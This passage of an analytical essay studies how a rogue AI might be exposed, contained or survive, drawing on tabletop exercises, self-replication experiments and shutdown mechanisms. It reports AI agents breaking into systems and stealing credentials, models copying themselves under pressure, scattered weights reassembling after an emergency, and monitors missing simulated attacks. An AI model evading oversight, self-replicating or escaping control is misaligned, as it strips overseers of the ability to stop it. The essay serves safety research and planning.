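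European exercises produced another measure that could hinder a hidden AI by accident. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. One proposal for protecting infrastructure was to restrict access to FlowGPT, which would also cut off an AI that was posing as a criminal and buying access to the model. In the second turn, the organisers introduced an equally capable model that anyone could download, so restricting FlowGPT would no longer keep that capability from attackers.

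The officials in Europe also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. This would be a bigger problem if that model were secretly the attacker. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for the political aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. The event could be caused by rogue agents or by a person misusing a model, and Curi expects a fight over blame either way. A company might therefore gain little by claiming that a criminal had misused its model, but it could gain a lot if officials blamed a foreign state that had never used it.

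### What the players did not have to do

The RAND players had good reason to suspect an AI from the start, because the series of exercises was about advanced AI and RAND had invited many of them for their work on the subject. They discussed a rogue AI as one of several suspects, but real officials might never consider one.

Nobody tried to deceive the players either. In the first turn they didn't know who was responsible, whereas a successful false flag would have led them to blame the wrong party. The organisers announced the culprit after a week, and the players had no server logs or intercepted messages to argue over. In reality, some officials would probably keep suspecting China. A Council on Foreign Relations memo on cyberattacks warned that competing allegations would probably follow any public accusation. The Naval War College acknowledged a similar weakness in a 2017 war game, where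 the organisers sacrificed realism by telling players who was behind every attack.

The groups were also small, and one RAND run included only a single current or former official. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players favoured each response. The exercises are good evidence that experienced people see the choice of culprit as decisive, but poor evidence of how often a real government would choose wrongly. A better test would give some groups forged evidence against China and others none, then compare their decisions. RAND is considering a related change for future runs that would let players analyse and attribute the attack quickly.

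The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference then appeared, so the players had to consider both explanations. One participant concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The institute's account gives no tally of whom the players blamed.

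In July 2026, CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise set members of Congress against an AI agent that played China in a crisis over Taiwan. The agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The members knew which state it represented, so they did not have to work out who was behind the attacks.

### The outages of November 2026

Officials and the public can also make the opposite mistake of suspecting an AI when there has been no attack. On 11 November 2026, a Microsoft outage disrupted email and other workplace tools worldwide. Two days later, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had problems within the next four days.

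Attention soon turned to AI. Mathis (2026) reported in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that panic buying followed the disruptions. Goldstein (2026) argued in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that the outages were not attacks, though the title raised the possibility that AI was involved.

Associated Press journalists Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the official explanations for recent outages in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals or other hostile actors had caused them. The companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and ruled out AI agents as the cause. JPMorgan blamed a software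 bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

Companies want to reassure their customers, so a bare denial would be weak evidence. A specific diagnosis such as Microsoft's is stronger, because its engineers can check whether the defect produces the failure. Seven outages in a week can happen by chance, without coordination. If outages of this kind happened at random twice a week on average, a week with seven or more would occur about once every four years. Journalists are also more likely to report a hotel chain's sign-in problems when they are already writing about outages.

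AI played an indirect part in at least one case. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations rushed to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching was why some NSA systems had not restarted properly. Systems at separate organisations can therefore fail at around the same time without an attack, because the organisations are responding to the same warning. The NSA's trouble also suggests that hurried defensive work can cause problems of its own.

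Grantham-Philips and colleagues also reported a real intrusion, citing an anonymous source, into an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available information. It was unclear who was responsible. Much of the public speculation, however, concerned outages that apparently had no attacker.

If officials had treated the outages as the work of a rogue AI, they might have isolated data centres and cut off more services while engineers were trying to restore them. They might also have been slower to believe the next warning about an AI, even if the warning was correct.

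## Whether being exposed would end the AI

Suppose officials correctly conclude that an AI hired Tomas. Whether this ends the AI depends on how far it has spread by then and on what counts as ending it.

### Four things that could end

Ending the AI could mean stopping one run (one agent at work on one task), deleting the copies on one company's servers, or deleting every copy of the weights anywhere. Each requires people to know different things. Even after every copy was deleted, the developer might train a later model by the same methods and accidentally give it the same goal.

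| What ends | What people have to know | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| One run | That an agent is misbehaving, and which machine or account it is using | Other runs of the same model |
| The copies on one company's servers | Which model it is, and that the company holds it | Copies elsewhere |
| Every copy of the weights | The location of every machine that holds one | The training methods that produced the goal |
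| The goal | Why training produced it | Similar goals in other companies' models |

Stopping a run takes the least knowledge. AISI's staff stopped theirs within an hour of an alert, before anyone had worked out what the agent believed. If police thought the warehouse that received Tomas's parcels belonged to smugglers and raided it, they would unplug the AI without suspecting it was there. But they would have no reason to look for a second warehouse. Identifying the AI gives people a reason to search for the remaining copies, and the search succeeds only if they find all of them.

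To eliminate the AI's misaligned goal, the developer has to work out what went wrong in training. Identifying the AI helps because it shows which model to examine. If nobody finds the flaw, people could delete every copy and face the same problem again a year later.

### No country to hide in

Exposure did not stop the GRU, whose officers were in Russia, where American police could not arrest them. An AI acting alone has no territory, population or army to protect it. It also has no legal standing, so the owner of a server who finds it there can delete it without a trial.

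Rival governments would also have a common interest in stopping it. Few human adversaries would unite the United States and China, but Smith and colleagues found that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises regarded China as a necessary partner against a rogue AI.

However, a government that found a copy might keep it. The weights of an advanced model are valuable, and the AI could offer to work for its captors in return for protection. Two governments that each suspected the other of keeping a copy might both keep one. A government that kept the AI would give it the territory it lacked, but would also control its electricity and know that it had deceived people before, so the AI might survive only in confinement.

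Some of the AI's partners might also keep working with it after it was exposed. Tomas thought he was working for a spy and might quit if he learned the truth, but a partner who cared only about the money could carry on. People who depend on an AI's work may be a greater obstacle to shutting it down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists, as one example of lost control, a society that can't collectively decide to switch off systems it relies on.

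This kind of resistance would help an AI that an institution has openly put in charge of its supplies more than it would help the AI behind Viktor, which has no public to defend it. But if Viktor's AI were an escaped copy of a popular model, officials might pressure the developer to withdraw that model, and millions of customers could lose a service while the escaped copy kept running.

### Power, chips and an identical copy

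An AI can't run without hardware and electricity. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, some of the most advanced models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. Models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. An escaped copy would probably have to rent space in somebody else's data centre or assemble a lot of equipment. A hosting company could close its account, or a power company could cut off electricity to the building.

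Both companies would first need to know which customer to disconnect. Investigators who identify the model know what kind of machine to look for, but many businesses rent such machines for ordinary work. Investigators also have to find every copy. If an AI has 20 copies and the search has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is only about 12 percent. At 99 percent per copy, it is 82 percent. With a thousand copies, the search would almost certainly miss some even at 99 percent per copy.

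The developer could help the searchers by studying an identical copy of the AI, an advantage police have never had with a human fugitive. The developer's staff could put the copy in Viktor's position thousands of times and record which hosting companies it chose, how it paid them and what it wrote to couriers. They could also look for habits that the AI doesn't know it has, and test which defences work against it.

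The duplicate would not know where the warehouse was, because it would lack the escaped AI's records. The escaped AI could also anticipate the method and pick its hosting company at random from a list of 200, in which case studying the duplicate would reveal only that the choice was random. The duplicate may also behave differently because it is in a laboratory. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that models may act differently in tests. Studying a duplicate would therefore probably help more with recognising the AI than with finding it.

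### Whether models can copy themselves

The argument that an AI could survive exposure depends heavily on copies existing in places the developer doesn't control. In 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. AISI's RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025, divided the necessary skills into four groups: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on other machines and staying there.

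*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 kinds of task when it had ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model can reach that score with about a 7 percent chance of success each time. An AI whose first failure alerted a security team would not get ten attempts. RepliBench also scored the tasks separately, so it didn't show that any model could complete the whole sequence.

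Air and colleagues, most of them at the research group Palisade, tested most of the steps together. They told an agent to break into a server, steal login details and install a working copy of a model there, along with the agent's instructions and software. Each server ran a web application with one easily exploited weakness and no other defences. The results below exclude runs in which the model refused, which is reasonable here because an AI would not refuse to pursue its own goals.

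| Attacking model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate was for installing a copy of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Opus ran on its provider's machines and had no access to its own weights, so the result does not show that it could have escaped. A closed model would first have to steal its weights from its developer, and the experiment left that step out. Qwen models copying their own weights had success rates from 0 to 33 percent.

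A copy can also make further copies. In one test, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It exploited a different weakness each time and took 2 hours and 41 minutes in all, with no human help after the first instruction. However, each machine had a powerful processor that few ordinary servers have. In a separate series with a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. An agent that fails can try again if nobody has noticed the attempt.

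### Televisions and ovens

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months from copying themselves across cheap devices without powerful processors, such as smart ovens and television boxes. In one demonstration, the team split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly.

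The team also planted an AI worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer, in a simulated network of eight such devices. With the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. Small models also did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that success at setting up the model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

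Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the target machines required no password. His objection is fair when applied to breaking in. Air's agents did have to break in, but they needed expensive processors. Neither experiment shows an AI carrying out the whole process on real household devices, though each covers part of what the other leaves out.

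The AIs in both experiments were also ordered to spread, so the experiments measured their ability to do so and not their inclination. Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harder test of this kind, in which an automated process keeps shrinking the agent's services to reclaim resources. An exposed AI would face similar pressure from people trying to shut it down.

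The AI's size limits what it could gain from such devices. If memory needs grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a 5-trillion-parameter model would need nearly 2,900 television boxes, and passing data between them might make it too slow to be useful. An AI clever enough to run Viktor's operation may therefore be too big to run on these devices. It could leave a smaller model on them with instructions to carry on, but that model would be worse at dealing with Tomas. Size will become less of a limit as small models improve.

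### From copying to surviving

To keep running, an AI that can copy itself also has to pay for machines or steal them, keep its copies working towards the same goal, and adapt when defenders change their methods. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 could not even pay for a phone number.

If the AI lives on hacked devices, its survival depends on whether it copies itself faster than defenders remove the copies. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of small models to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove more than about 21 percent of the copies each day to make it shrink. If it doubled every week, just over 9 percent a day would be enough. Defenders might manage this on a company's computers, where one team can install a fix everywhere. It would probably be harder on home appliances such as ovens, which few people ever update.

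Rapid copying also makes an AI easier to notice. An AI that runs on only two rented machines is hard to find, but a single raid could shut it down. If it spreads to a million devices, it becomes hard to eradicate, but somebody could discover it on any one of them. A hidden sponsor such as the AI behind Viktor would have to choose between staying secret and making enough copies to survive, at least until it was exposed and no longer needed to limit its copying.

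Developers have meanwhile given replication less weight in their rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped it from the abilities that trigger one of its higher levels of safeguards. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

### Containing an AI that has spread

The size of the AI's head start largely determines what a government can still do. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible". Planning a response makes sense only for the first kind. For the second, people have to prepare in advance so that they can still regain control, for instance by fitting power stations with physical off switches that no hacker can bypass.

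An escaped AI is most vulnerable just after it gets out. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which it still depends on machines that people can identify and has not yet set up spares. Exposure during that period could well end it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so officials could spend part of this period arguing about whether there is an emergency.

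Containment stops the AI from acting freely, but people still have to remove it before they can safely lift the restrictions. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that divides its weights among many household devices before its enemies shut down the networks. A small program on those devices monitors news reports and, when they indicate that the emergency is over, reassembles the model and gives it a prompt that the AI wrote beforehand. People could rule this out by replacing all the equipment, but he thinks they would probably do so only after an almost existential disaster.

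Authorities may also tolerate an exposed AI that does little damage. Gruetzemacher suggests that they should take a measure only when the AI's harm is roughly as great as the harm the measure itself would do. By that standard, no government should close a national network to stop an AI with a few couriers. Stix and colleagues grade the severity of a loss of control separately from its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. An AI that was hard to remove but did modest harm might survive exposure for years because removing it completely would do more harm than tolerating it.

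### RAND's three last resorts

In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered the opposite extreme. In his scenario, an AI is spreading around the world and threatens catastrophe, and the United States has to act alone at short notice. He examined three options that might have global reach.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But each weapon would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would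 take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover before it can produce another strong pulse.

Even then, the pulse might not disable its main target, large data centres. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and these centres may have similar protection. The pulse could wreck the electricity grid, which would hurt the AI but might hurt people more. It would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

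He then considers shutting down the internet, and describes three ways to try it:

- **Routing:** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew these announcements, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
- **Names:** Computers look up the numerical address behind a web name in a directory that ultimately depends on 12 organisations, nine of them American. Without them, most lookups would fail after about a day. An AI could avoid the problem by storing the numbers.
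- **Cables and exchanges:** There are more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

All three methods could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But none would delete any copies, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet. An AI that already had everything it needed in one warehouse might be barely affected.

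Vermeer's remaining option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power it needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find its copies and delete them. A hunter might have to be as independent as the rogue AI, in which case people could lose control of it too. But it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, though he calls them highly speculative.

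His pessimism applies to an AI that is already almost everywhere. He deliberately left out lengthy negotiations with other countries, so the study doesn't test the argument that rival states would unite against an AI. He recommends arranging such cooperation before a crisis. He also left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better when the targets are known. For example, if all the copies of Viktor's AI were in three warehouses and the police knew the addresses, the police would need only a warrant and someone to turn off the electricity.

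### What exposure led to in 2026

In the incidents of 2026, the people in charge of the machines could stop the agents as soon as they decided to. AISI halted all its test runs, and Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. But the agents later broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems.

It is not clear that any developer withdrew a model because of these incidents. Anthropic still had Mythos 5 afterwards, and its researchers reran it to study what had gone wrong. Exposure gave developers a reason to look for the behaviour in later models. When Anthropic recreated a faulty test, its newer models did better than Mythos 5 but still sometimes took severely harmful action, so exposing the behaviour in one model did not remove it from the next.

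OpenAI also changed how it responds to alarms. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an AI monitor reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in June on-call staff let testing continue after an alert. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

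Half an hour may be fast enough in some cases. The Qwen model in Air's experiment took an average of 54 minutes to break into each new machine and set up a copy there, and a much larger model would take longer to transfer. But the half hour starts only when the monitor detects something. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a monitor had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time, so automatic shutdown would not have helped with those 20.

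Automatic shutdown can also stop harmless work. If a company's agents did a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in ten thousand, it would raise 100 false alarms a day. Staff who had to review each one within half an hour might start dismissing them too easily. If the company let the monitor stop tasks without human review, customers would lose work for no reason, and managers might be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

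Other shutdown systems cut off the credentials or computing power an agent needs. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can block an agent's credentials, and a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Blocking credentials would stop an agent that works through a company's accounts, but not a copy running on its own hardware. Chip licensing could stop that copy too, even if nobody knew where it was, unless it could defeat the mechanism. The proposal would require countries with access to advanced chips to coordinate, and chips already in use without the mechanism would keep working.

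### Why supervised agents say little about scattered copies

The agents of 2026 were easy to stop because they ran under an operator's control. None of them is known to have taken its own weights, so no independent copy kept running after the operator stopped it. An escaped AI could use the same model and behave the same way, but if someone found one of the machines it ran on, it could lose only the copy on that machine.

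These incidents therefore don't show how often a hunt for scattered copies would succeed. More incidents of the same kind wouldn't show it either, because operators stopping agents on their own machines don't have to find an unknown warehouse or persuade a foreign hosting company to act.

The delays in these incidents are more informative. OpenAI made its public admission 24 days after its first alert. The delay did not let the agents escape, because OpenAI still controlled the machines. But an AI that started with one independent copy and doubled its number of copies every three days would have had 256 in those 24 days.
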